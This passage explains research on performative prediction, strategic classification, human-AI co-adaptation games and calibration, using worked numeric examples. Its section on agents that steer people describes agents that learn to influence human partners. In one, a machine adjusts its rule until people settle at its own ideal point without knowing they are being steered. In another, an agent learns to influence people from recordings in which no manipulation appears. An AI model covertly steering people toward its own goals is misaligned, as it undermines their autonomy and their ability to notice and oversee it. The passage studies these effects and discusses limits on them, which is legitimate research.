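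Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than on participants' answers, because real retraining would have required several experiments in a row. They assumed that each new model would match the quality of the answers before it. They acknowledge that models trained on people's answers would probably develop differently. Such models could repeat people's typical mistakes, and people may be worse at noticing errors they would have made themselves.

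The task was also a mild test of retraining, because the best way to fill a knapsack stays the same whatever the model suggests. The model could influence only how close people came to the best solution. A crossing has no fixed right answer, because the model predicts pedestrians' behavior and the car changes that behavior.

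## Training for the response that deployment will cause

Retraining accounts for people's behavior only after a model has changed it. Engineers can instead estimate how people would respond to each model they might deploy, then choose the one that would perform best once people have responded. In performative prediction, this means estimating the distribution map and looking for the optimal model rather than a stable one. Lucas wanted economists to evaluate policies in much the same way. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that engineers who know the map well enough to simulate it can do this before deployment. Usually, engineers have to estimate the map from data, and errors in the estimate affect which model they choose.

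### A game with two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple form of the problem. Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents who find this out can buy books that nobody reads.

In strategic classification, the designer moves first and publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people based on their features $x$. Each person then moves by changing their features to $\Delta(x)$, if being accepted is worth more to them than the change costs. The designer's score is the share of people the rule gets right:

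$$\Pr\{h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\}$$

The rule $f$ is applied to the changed features, but the correct decision $h(x)$ depends on the original ones. The designer therefore can't score well just by making people easier to predict, which is how the optimal model at the pedestrian crossing scored well.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 1 to 100, with 1% of applicants at each score, and those who start at 60 or above would repay. A loan is worth $210 to an applicant. Raising the score costs $20 per point and doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, so applicants will buy up to ten points if that gets them the loan.

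| Published threshold | Original scores that get a loan | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 and above | 10% |
| 65 | 55 and above | 5% |
| 70 | 60 and above | 0% |

A lender who anticipates the response sets the threshold at 70, but one who starts at 60 and retrains stops at 65. At 60, everyone whose score started between 50 and 60 applies with a score of exactly 60. Ten in eleven of them default, so the retrained rule requires 61. The threshold then rises a point at a time until it reaches 65, where six in eleven of the applicants at the threshold repay. Rejecting them would cause more mistakes than it prevented, so the threshold stays at 65, with 5% of decisions still wrong.

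The threshold of 70 imposes a cost on applicants rather than the lender, because those who started between 60 and 69 now spend $20 to $200 each to get loans they deserved anyway.

It also works perfectly only because everyone pays the same for a point. If half the applicants pay $40 per point, they buy at most five points, and no threshold gets the error below 2.5%. At a threshold of 67, for example, a bad risk who started at 57 and a good risk who started at 62 can both reach 67, and the lender cannot tell them apart.

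Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a near-optimal rule when costs have a convenient form, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that even finding a locally best rule is computationally hard.

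### A field test in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report what they believe is the first test of such a rule on people who could actually game it. With the Busara Center in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use phone records to decide how much to lend. Gaming is a known problem for these lenders, and the paper cites a news report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out one company's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

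Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to its estimate of their income, intelligence or another characteristic.

To measure how hard gaming is, the researchers sent each participant a weekly "challenge". In control weeks the payment did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could observe people's normal behavior. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each evening text. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers drew the rate at random from six values. Two were negative, so some people lost money each time they performed the chosen behavior.

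The researchers assumed that small changes are cheap and that larger ones get steadily harder. If a person normally makes $x_0$ calls a week, making $x$ calls costs them $\tfrac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2$. With a payment of $\beta$ per call, their best response is

$$x = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

The size of the change therefore gives $c$. For outgoing texts, $c$ was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, $c$ was 0.48, so the same payment per call should produce about two extra calls a week. People also differed in how easily they could change their habits, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

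If $y$ is the payment a person should receive, the robust rule chooses a base payment $\alpha$ and a rate $\beta$ to minimize the average of

$$\Big[\,y - \alpha - \beta\Big(x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}\Big)\Big]^2$$

An ordinary rule leaves out $\beta/c$. In practice each rule used up to three behaviors, and the researchers averaged over the differences between people. The ordinary rule for income added 0.63 cents per call made, subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent and added a little for texts received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but subtracted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

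In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the type of rule and whether participants could see it. Those who could see it got the formula in plain words and a calculator for trying out different behavior. The table shows the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics.

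| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and disclosing it raised the error by 9.3%. The 51-cent gap between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), had about a fifth as many weeks of disclosed-rule data and reported a performance loss of 8% from disclosure with the robust rule.

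The result for income alone is much weaker. The disclosed robust rule had an error of $3.48 and the ordinary one $3.68, a difference that could easily be chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of about $3.60. Neither rule was much use for finding high earners. The pooled result depends on the other characteristics, some of which are phone habits, such as the number of texts a person sent in an ordinary week.

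The researchers also had to use preliminary cost estimates, and a mistake in their calculations slightly distorted the robust rules for part of the experiment. They calculate that the median rule still captured 90% of the improvement possible under their final model.

People who could not see the rule often responded in the wrong direction. Those who knew only that the app rewarded high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these estimates are noisy. Across all the hidden rules, only 39% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75% for disclosed rules. These participants adapted to a rule they had imagined, like job applicants who expect an AI assessor to reward logic. For hidden rules, assuming that nobody changed their behavior predicted the rules' errors better than the response model did.

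### Gaming and real improvement

In the lending example, buying points changed only the score. Suppose instead that applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, and that anyone who reaches 60 this way will repay the loan. With a threshold of 60, applicants who started between 50 and 59 reach 60, get loans and repay them, so the lender makes no mistakes. With a threshold of 70, they cannot reach it, so they don't try. The lender rejects them, and since they would have defaulted, it again makes no mistakes.

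The two thresholds are equally accurate, but an extra 10% of applicants become creditworthy with the lower one. The lender should therefore choose 70 if people are gaming the score and 60 if they are improving. It cannot tell which they are doing from its old records, because these show only that people with high scores repay more often, which is true in both cases.

To find out, the lender needs to know what happens to repayment when someone's score changes. It could help randomly chosen applicants pay off their debts and see whether they default less. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) proved in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement has to solve a causal problem of this kind.

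The Kenyan challenges measured how payments change phone use, but not whether phone use changes anything else. This was enough for their purpose, because sending fewer texts will not raise anyone's income. Björkegren and colleagues say that their model does not cover behavior that affects the outcome, such as "gaming" a test by studying. The model would give test scores less weight because studying raises them.

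Treating every response as gaming can discourage changes that a designer should want. Fybish and Susnjak report a similar criticism by Khosrowi, who argues that correcting models for people's responses may deny the benefits those responses can bring. Even pure gaming can be informative if the people a rule is meant to identify are also the ones who can game it most easily.

### When the response model is wrong

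A lender that misjudges the cost of a point can do worse than one that ignores gaming. In the original example, points cost $20 and change only the score, and a lender that ignores gaming gets 10% of its decisions wrong. If the lender believes points cost $30, it expects people to buy seven, sets the threshold at 67 and gets 3% wrong. If it believes they cost $10, it expects people to buy 21, sets the threshold at 81 and gets 11% wrong, because it rejects everyone whose score started between 60 and 70.

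*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) defends the use of imperfect response models. The method is to deploy a range of models, fit a simple response model to the behavior that follows, and use it to choose the model with the lowest estimated performative risk. If the response model is wrong, it adds an error that more data will not remove, but sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. Methods that assume nothing about people's responses avoid the permanent error, but they learn far more slowly because they have to try so many models.

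A short calculation shows why a roughly correct response model is good enough. Let $\mathrm{PR}$ be the true performative risk and $\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}$ the estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\eta$ for any candidate. If $\hat\theta$ is the candidate that looks best and $\theta^*$ the one that is best, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\hat\theta) \le \widehat{\mathrm{PR}}(\hat\theta) + \eta \le \widehat{\mathrm{PR}}(\theta^*) + \eta \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta^*) + 2\eta$$

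If the estimated error rate is never off by more than two percentage points, the chosen model's error rate is within four points of the best model's.

The work in Kenya gives this argument some support. The response model greatly overestimated the damage from disclosing the ordinary rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. But it correctly predicted that the robust rules would do better, forecasting an error of $4.02 when the actual error was $4.13.

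The researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). A rule based on them would still have achieved about 80% of the robust rule's predicted advantage over the ordinary one for income, but none of it for intelligence. Both figures come from the researchers' own model of behavior, not from a test with people.

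An imperfect response model can also be a starting point for retraining. In a simulation in the 2020 paper, the ordinary rule had an average squared error of 3,961 once people gamed it. A robust rule had an error of 10.8, even though it assumed costs twice as high as the real ones and ignored how one behavior affects the cost of another. Two rounds of retraining reduced this to 2.5, close to the 1.9 that the correct costs would have given. The researchers chose this simulation to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, so the gap will usually be much smaller.

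The guarantee holds only if $\eta$ covers every candidate, including those unlike anything the designer has tried. Nobody knows $\eta$ in advance, and a search for the lowest estimated risk tends to pick candidates whose risk the response model underestimates. A company could limit its search to candidates close to those it has already tested, but it might then miss the best one.

Fitting the response model also requires deliberately varying the system's behavior, which is riskier with cars than with phone payments. A car company could safely vary only small things, such as how early a car begins to slow down, and would have to guess how far the results apply to larger changes.

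People may also find easier ways to game a rule over time, so measurements taken over a few weeks may overstate how hard it is to game. The researchers tried to allow for this by discussing ways to change each kind of behavior with participants when they joined. The model still assumes that the difficulty of changing stays fixed for each person and that people who see a rule respond fully within the week.

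## Agents that model how a person will change

The researchers in Kenya measured how people respond to payments, chose a rule and left it in place. But an agent that works with the same person for hours can keep updating its model of that person as they change. The most cautious methods only infer what the person is doing now, while others also assume something about how the person learns.

### Inferring a partner's current strategy

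*CooT* and the latent-strategy agent both play Overcooked and adjust to a partner without retraining. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes how the latent-strategy agent was built. Researchers recorded games between AI agents with varied habits, then trained a neural network to compress a stretch of a player's behavior into a few numbers that predict the player's next actions. These numbers represent the player's strategy, which is called "latent" because nobody observes it directly. A clustering algorithm sorted the strategies into types, and the cooperating agent then trained with simulated partners of each type, with the type as one of its inputs.

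A new partner comes without a label, so during play the agent keeps a weight $w_c$ for each type $c$. Each type predicts the partner's next action. If $p_c$ is the probability that type $c$ gave to the action the partner then took, the update is

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-s)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\,\eta}} + \frac{s}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of types, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and $s$ is a small share of the weight that the agent spreads evenly over all types. The agent plays its best response to the type with the most weight. Only the weights change during a game.

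The even share matters when a partner switches strategy. Suppose there are two types, $\eta$ is 1, and each action is three times as likely under the partner's actual type. After 100 actions of one type, an agent without the even share would favor that type by $3^{100}$ to 1, and would need 100 actions of the other type to return to even odds. If $s$ is 2%, the other type always keeps at least 1% of the weight and becomes the favored type after about four actions. In a test with program partners, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. A version without the even share did not detect the change and earned less in the second half.

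In one study, 119 people each played one game with the latent-strategy agent and one with each of two other agents. Teams scored highest with the latent-strategy agent, but it can only recognize strategies that resemble those in its training data, all of which came from programs.

*CooT* does not use types. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it takes as input the current situation and a record of its last five games with the same partner. The researchers created 36 program partners with hidden preferences and trained a best-response agent for each. The transformer learned to predict what that agent would do, given records of earlier games with the partner. During play the network stays fixed, and each new game replaces the oldest one in the input.

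Thirty-six people each played 32 rounds in the Coordination Ring kitchen, eight in a row with each of four agents. The average score was 63.5 with CooT and between 40.5 and 53.0 with the others, and half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. The evidence that people noticed it adapting is weaker. They rated its adaptivity at 3.1 and the runner-up's at 2.9, and the reported margins for the two agents' scores overlap.

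When the researchers switched program partners without warning, CooT took between one and six games to recover. Its performance fell when the input held more than five games, which the researchers attribute to old games that no longer reflect how the partner plays.

Both agents respond to a change after it has happened. The latent-strategy agent's even share gives every type the same small chance of coming next, whatever the agent has just done. But a person who has collided with an agent three times is more likely to start keeping clear of it than to take up some unrelated habit. Newer work often makes the same simplification. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, assume that a partner's strategy stays fixed for a whole game. Their agent chooses among several learned "skills" to suit the partner, and 24 people scored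 more with it than with an older agent in all five kitchens. (The scores imply gains of 30% to 75%, although the text gives 22% to 47%.)

### Whether to insist or give way

Nikolaidis and colleagues' bounded-memory adaptation model describes how a person's plan changes in response to a robot's. "Bounded memory" means that the person judges the robot's plan only from its last few steps. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot moving a table together, which they can turn clockwise or counter-clockwise. If they disagree on the direction, the person switches to the robot's plan at the next step with probability $\alpha$, called the person's adaptability.

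Suppose that moving the table takes 20 seconds clockwise and 40 seconds counter-clockwise. The robot wants to go clockwise, the person starts the other way, and each standoff wastes five seconds. If the robot insists until the person switches, there will be $1/\alpha$ standoffs on average, so the expected time is

$$20 + \frac{5}{\alpha}$$

Giving way takes 40 seconds, so insisting is faster if $\alpha$ is above 0.25.

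The robot does not know $\alpha$ at the start, but can learn about it by insisting. Suppose half of people have an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and the other half 0.1. The chance that a new person switches after one standoff is then 45%. A switch saves 20 seconds, so a standoff saves nine seconds on average and takes five, and the robot should insist once. If the person holds out, the chance that their $\alpha$ is 0.8 drops from 50% to 18%, and the chance that they switch next time is 23%. Another standoff would save 4.5 seconds on average and still take five, so the robot should now give way.

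| Robot's policy | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Give way at once | 40 seconds |
| Insist until the person switches | 48 seconds |
| Insist once, then give way | 36 seconds |

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) adds that the chance of switching depends partly on how sure the person is of the robot's plan, so people are less likely to follow a robot that wavers.

According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), robots that used this kind of reasoning when working with people performed significantly better than robots that always adapted to the person. People trusted both kinds of robot about equally. Kumar and colleagues list two studies of the model, with 69 and 170 participants.

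The model treats adaptability as a fixed trait, which is reasonable for one session. But someone who moves tables with this robot every day will notice that it insists on its route exactly once before giving way. If they prefer their own route, their best response is to hold out for five seconds. Once everyone does this, the policy has reduced the adaptability it relies on. Every trip then takes 45 seconds, and the robot would do better to give way immediately.

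### When both sides learn

To predict where repeated adjustment ends, researchers treat the person and the machine as players in a game. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three online experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height was their cost, which depended on their own action $h$ and on an action $m$ that a machine chose and the screen did not show. The machine had its own cost:

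$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

The machine's best response is always to copy the person, so $m = h$. The person's cost has a different formula, and their best response to a fixed $m$ is $h = m/3 - 2/15$. Both conditions hold when $h$ and $m$ are both −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, the same kind as in the crosswalk game.

A person who takes the machine's copying into account can do better. With $m = h$, the person's cost becomes

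$$0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$$

which is lowest at $h = 0.2$. This point is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. One side leads by choosing its action with the other's response in mind, and the other follows.

Chasnov and colleagues first varied the machine's speed. At each update, it closed some fraction of the gap between its action and the person's. When the fraction was zero, people settled near the Nash equilibrium, and when the machine copied them at once, they settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium. They didn't need to understand the machine to do this, because the bar already included its instant response, so people who simply shrank the bar ended up leading. The result at zero is less informative, because the researchers had fixed that machine at its Nash action and people only had to minimize a fixed cost function.

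In the next experiment, the machine shifted its action slightly, measured how far the person's action moved in response, and switched to the rule that would be best given that response. People then adapted to the new rule, and the machine measured again. Its measurements were close to the theoretical predictions, yet over ten rounds the outcome moved in the person's favor and against the machine. The change was significant in the rules the two sides used but not in their actions. A more accurate model of a person can therefore leave a machine worse off if the person adapts to how the machine uses that model.

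In the remaining experiment, the machine had no model of the person. It tried two slightly different rules of the form $m = Lh$, compared its own cost under each, and moved $L$ in the direction that lowered the cost. Its ideal outcome was for both actions to be zero. At $L = 5/11$, the terms that had drawn the person away from zero cancel, so zero becomes the person's best choice too. People moved close to zero, and by the end the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, though with only 20 people the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

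The cost formulas give these values at the outcomes that theory predicts:

| What the machine does | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its Nash action | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person at once | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Responds to its measurements of the person | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its rule to lower its own cost | 0.096 | 0 |

The experiments lasted 10 to 14 minutes and continuously showed people the exact value of their cost function. Few real tasks provide this, though some physical tasks come closer. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that assists wrist movements while estimating the person's cost function. For a representative participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds.

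### Information that assumes the machine will stay put

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) varied how fast the AI adapted and what people saw. Thirty people saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a grid of shaded dots around their cursor, which showed what the cost would be at nearby positions if the AI kept its current action. A faster AI moved both groups from the Nash equilibrium toward the Stackelberg equilibrium, but people with the grid stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium overall.

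Such a display can mislead, as the earlier game shows. A person at 0.2 with a machine that copies them has a loss of 0.080. A map drawn for a machine that stays at 0.2 would show a loss of 0.044 if the person moved to about −0.07. When the person moves there, the machine follows and the loss rises to 0.108. If they keep following the map, they end up at −0.2 with a loss of 0.144. Engineers make the same mistake when they retrain a model as if people's behavior would stay the same.

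In the group that saw the circle, people's costs fell as the AI learned faster. The AI's own cost was lowest at a middle speed because its ideal point in this game lies exactly halfway between the two equilibria, so an outcome partway between them gave it a low cost. With other cost functions, a different speed could be best, so this result is not a reason to build agents that learn at a middle speed.

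### Mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may try to teach it by choosing actions that reveal their goal. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call this person pedagogic, call someone who just pursues the goal literal, and ask what happens when a robot mistakes one for the other.

Suppose a robot watches one person walk by to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and starts out thinking that either answer is equally likely. If it is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person, who is just trying to get somewhere, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. The robot then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one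 in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was only walking to work.

The opposite mistake is milder. A robot that takes a teacher literally learns that grass is allowed as soon as the teacher steps on it. If the teacher stays on the pavement, the robot correctly infers that grass is probably forbidden, but is less sure than it could be.

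Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. Let $H_0$ be a literal person and $H_1$ a teacher, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the robots that assume each. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The two outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well as not teaching when paired with the literal-minded robot. Mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching therefore can't do better than the reverse mistake.

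The test used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier study, who had crossed a grid where some tile colors took away points. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. As predicted, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even when people were trying to teach.

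Part of the reason is that people teach inconsistently. The model of a teacher fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people asked to teach, whereas the literal model fit better for 90% of those not asked to. In simulations, this inconsistency cut accuracy to 90% for the robot that assumes people are teaching, too small a drop to explain the whole result.

Giving this robot a more accurate model of how people teach did not help either. Milli and Dragan use a small example to prove that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse at inferring their goals. In their example, though, the robot also assumes that two goals are equally common when one is twice as common as the other. If the robot started with the correct frequencies, the model that predicts actions better would also infer goals better.

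The practical advice is to build simple robots that people find easy to teach. The proof doesn't cover a listener who skips songs to influence a music platform, because she and the platform may want different things.

### Agents that steer people

An agent that can predict how a person will change can also choose which change to bring about. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents such an agent. The paper's example is an automated car that has to slow the traffic behind it before a construction zone. A driver who meets the car for the first time slows down too, but if it seems to have braked for no reason, the driver will go around it the next day.

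The agent predicts the partner's next strategy from its record of their last encounter. It learns this by predicting what will happen to it in the next encounter, so nobody has to label the strategies. It then learns to maximize its total reward over many encounters, with no separate reward for influencing the partner.

A small calculation shows why influence emerges anyway. Suppose sharp braking earns the car three points today, but the driver overtakes it from then on and it earns nothing more. Gradual slowing earns two points every day. The car brakes sharply if it counts only today's points, but if it also counts tomorrow's, it slows gradually to earn four points instead of three, and the driver keeps following it.

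Xie and colleagues tested the method in four simulations and in air hockey between two robot arms. The opposing arm aimed away from wherever the agent had last blocked, and the agent learned to lure shots to the spot it could block best. The opponent changed its strategy by a simple rule, and people may be less predictable.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) showed in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn to influence people from recordings of people playing with each other. The agent combines pieces of behavior from different recordings. In a cooking task, for example, it can learn that putting a plate next to someone may prompt them to serve the food, even if nobody in the recordings used a plate that way. A company could therefore train an agent to steer people without first trying it on anyone, and a search of the training data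 for manipulation might find none.

### Limits on steering

Steering people's behavior can be useful, such as when a car calms traffic before a construction zone or a robot guides someone to the shorter route. Chasnov and colleagues say limits may be necessary where a machine's goals conflict with people's, but they do not specify any. Several are possible, and each has a weakness.

Developers could reward an agent only for immediate results. This would remove the automated car's incentive to manipulate a driver, but also its incentive to earn her trust. It would not have stopped the machine that steered people to its own ideal point, because that machine only compared its results from two 20-second trials at a time.

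They could also penalize an agent for moving people away from how they would otherwise have behaved, like the penalty on preference shifts in recommender systems. Such a penalty requires a good estimate of what people would have done without the agent. It also protects bad habits as much as good ones, so a robot might have to keep helping people carry the table the long way around.

Another option is to give the agent the person's own goal. Chasnov and colleagues mention assistive devices such as exoskeletons, whose designers can choose to minimize the wearer's energy use. Unlike energy use, most goals are not measurable, and an agent that infers them from behavior may be observing behavior it has already influenced. Comparable trust ratings, like those for the table-moving robots, offer little reassurance, since people can trust an agent without knowing that it is steering them.

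Telling people what the agent does may not protect them, though it seems the least intrusive limit. Even if participants had known that the machine would always set $m$ to 5/11 of their own action, an action of zero would still have given them the lowest bar, and zero was the machine's target. To do better, they would have had to accept a taller bar for a while, so that the rule worked poorly for the machine and it switched to another.

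## Calibration when predictions change behavior

An agent's forecasts can change what people do even if nobody designed the agent to steer them. Economists have long debated whether a public forecast can be right if people react to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued in his thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. For example, if a ministry predicts a wheat shortage, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent it.

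In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that a correct forecast can exist even when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose some voters sympathize with whichever candidate is behind, so that a forecast share of $p$ leads to an actual share of $0.75 - 0.25p$. A forecast of 70% leads to an actual share of 57.5%, but a forecast of 60% leads to 60%.

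More generally, let $g(p)$ be the outcome that follows a forecast of $p$, with both between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at $p = 0$ or above it at $p = 1$. If $g$ has no jumps, the two must therefore be equal at some $p$, so a correct forecast exists. This proof doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know $g$ to find that forecast. The proof also fails when people respond abruptly, like the drivers who all avoid a road once an app puts the chance of a jam at one half.

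### Forecasts that survive any response

In online calibration, a forecaster sees the outcome of each forecast before making the next. The forecasts must match the outcomes in the long run, even if an opponent sees each forecast first and tries to make it wrong.

A crude rule is enough if the average forecast only has to match the average outcome. The forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, predicts 1 if the total is zero or more, and otherwise predicts 0. The traffic app first forecasts a certain jam, so drivers stay away and the total falls to −1. It then forecasts no jam, so the road jams and the total returns to zero. The forecasts keep alternating and are wrong every evening, even though they average 50% and the road jams on 50% of evenings.

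Perdomo therefore requires much more than matching averages. If $x$ is what the forecaster knows about a case, $p$ the forecast and $y$ the outcome, then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every test } c \text{ in a chosen collection}$$

Each test $c$ sets how much each error counts. A test that equals 1 for cyclists and 0 for everyone else checks whether forecasts for cyclists are right on average. The test $c = p$ weights each error by the forecast. It detects the alternating forecasts because their errors count fully when the forecast is 1 and not at all when it is 0. A predictor that passes a rich collection of such tests is multicalibrated.

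K29, an algorithm that Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, achieves this. For each possible forecast, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases with similar forecasts. It then chooses a forecast that makes the sum zero, if one exists, so that no outcome can make its record much worse. With the traffic app and the two tests $c = 1$ and $c = p$, its forecasts gradually gather around 50%.

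Engineers turn the algorithm into a finished predictor by running it on $n$ cases, saving the forecasting rule it commits to before each one, and picking one of these rules at random for each later case. Perdomo proved that the resulting predictor is multicalibrated on the behavior it causes, and that finding it takes about as much data as it would if nobody reacted to the predictions. Farina and Perdomo later used the same kind of mixture of rules for retraining.

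For 100 tests and a million cases, the theorem limits the error on every test to about 0.02, with 95% confidence. But this error is averaged over all cases, including those the test ignores. If cyclists make up a fifth of cases, forecasts for them could still be off by about ten percentage points. For a group that makes up a hundredth of cases, the theorem gives no useful limit.

The predictor has to be random because there may be no single correct forecast. In one of Perdomo's examples, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A predictor that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, since the event happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49% after the higher one. It passes every test that changes smoothly with the forecast, because such a test treats two nearly identical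 forecasts almost the same way.

People, however, may be able to tell two nearly identical forecasts apart. If the traffic app switches between forecasting a 49.9% and a 50% chance of a jam, the road always jams after the first forecast and never after the second. A driver who notices this can predict the traffic perfectly from forecasts that are supposed to mean a jam is about as likely as not.

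The theorem allows people to respond to a forecast in any way, including abruptly, but it assumes that the features keep the same distribution and that the outcome depends only on the features and the current forecast. Patients who exaggerate their symptoms to get follow-up care break the first assumption. The driver who barely slows at a four-way stop breaks the second, because she is responding to cars she met last month.

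### Calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo also warns that a perfectly calibrated predictor can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose a coin lands heads with whatever probability $p$ someone forecasts. Every forecast is then calibrated, and the average squared error is $p(1-p)$.

| Forecast | Chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
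| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A forecaster who always says 50% makes the coin fair and has the highest error, while one who always says 100% makes it land heads every time and has no error. Both are equally well calibrated. In Perdomo's proof, which uses the earlier example with the one-point gap, the random predictor near 50% has an error of about 0.25, while a forecast of 0% or 100% has an error of 0.01. The random predictor is also performatively stable, so retraining would give no reason to replace it.

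The most accurate forecast may not lead to the best outcome, as at the pedestrian crossing. Perdomo notes that engineers can instead train a model for the outcome they want. They would then be choosing what should happen as well as predicting it.

### Prediction sets that widen after a miss

To plan a path past a pedestrian, a car must predict where she might be in the next second or two. Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region around such a prediction. Suppose engineers have recorded the size of a model's prediction errors in 99 earlier cases. They sort the errors and use the 90th smallest as the radius of a circle around the next prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The circle therefore has 90% coverage, meaning it contains the pedestrian 90% of the time.

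The old errors stop being a reliable guide once people change how they walk. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by adjusting the radius after every case. Let $\alpha$ be the desired miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method aims for in case $t$, so that the radius is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors. If $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

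$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss widens the next region and a hit narrows it slightly. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.05, and the recorded errors are spread evenly between zero and one meter.

| Case | $\alpha_t$ | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 m | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.945 m | Miss |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 m | Hit |
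| 4 | 0.015 | 0.985 m | Miss |
| 5 | −0.03 | Unlimited | Hit |

No region can have a negative miss rate, so in case 5 the method allows for every possible position. The radius jumps from about one meter to infinity because no quantile of the old errors can exceed the largest of them. Each hit adds 0.005, so it takes six cases to bring $\alpha_t$ back to zero. Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly recomputing the errors from recent data, which makes such jumps less likely. They also used a much smaller step, 0.005, in their experiments.

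They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage over two-year windows strayed from 90% only about as much as it would by chance, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed $\alpha_t$ failed.

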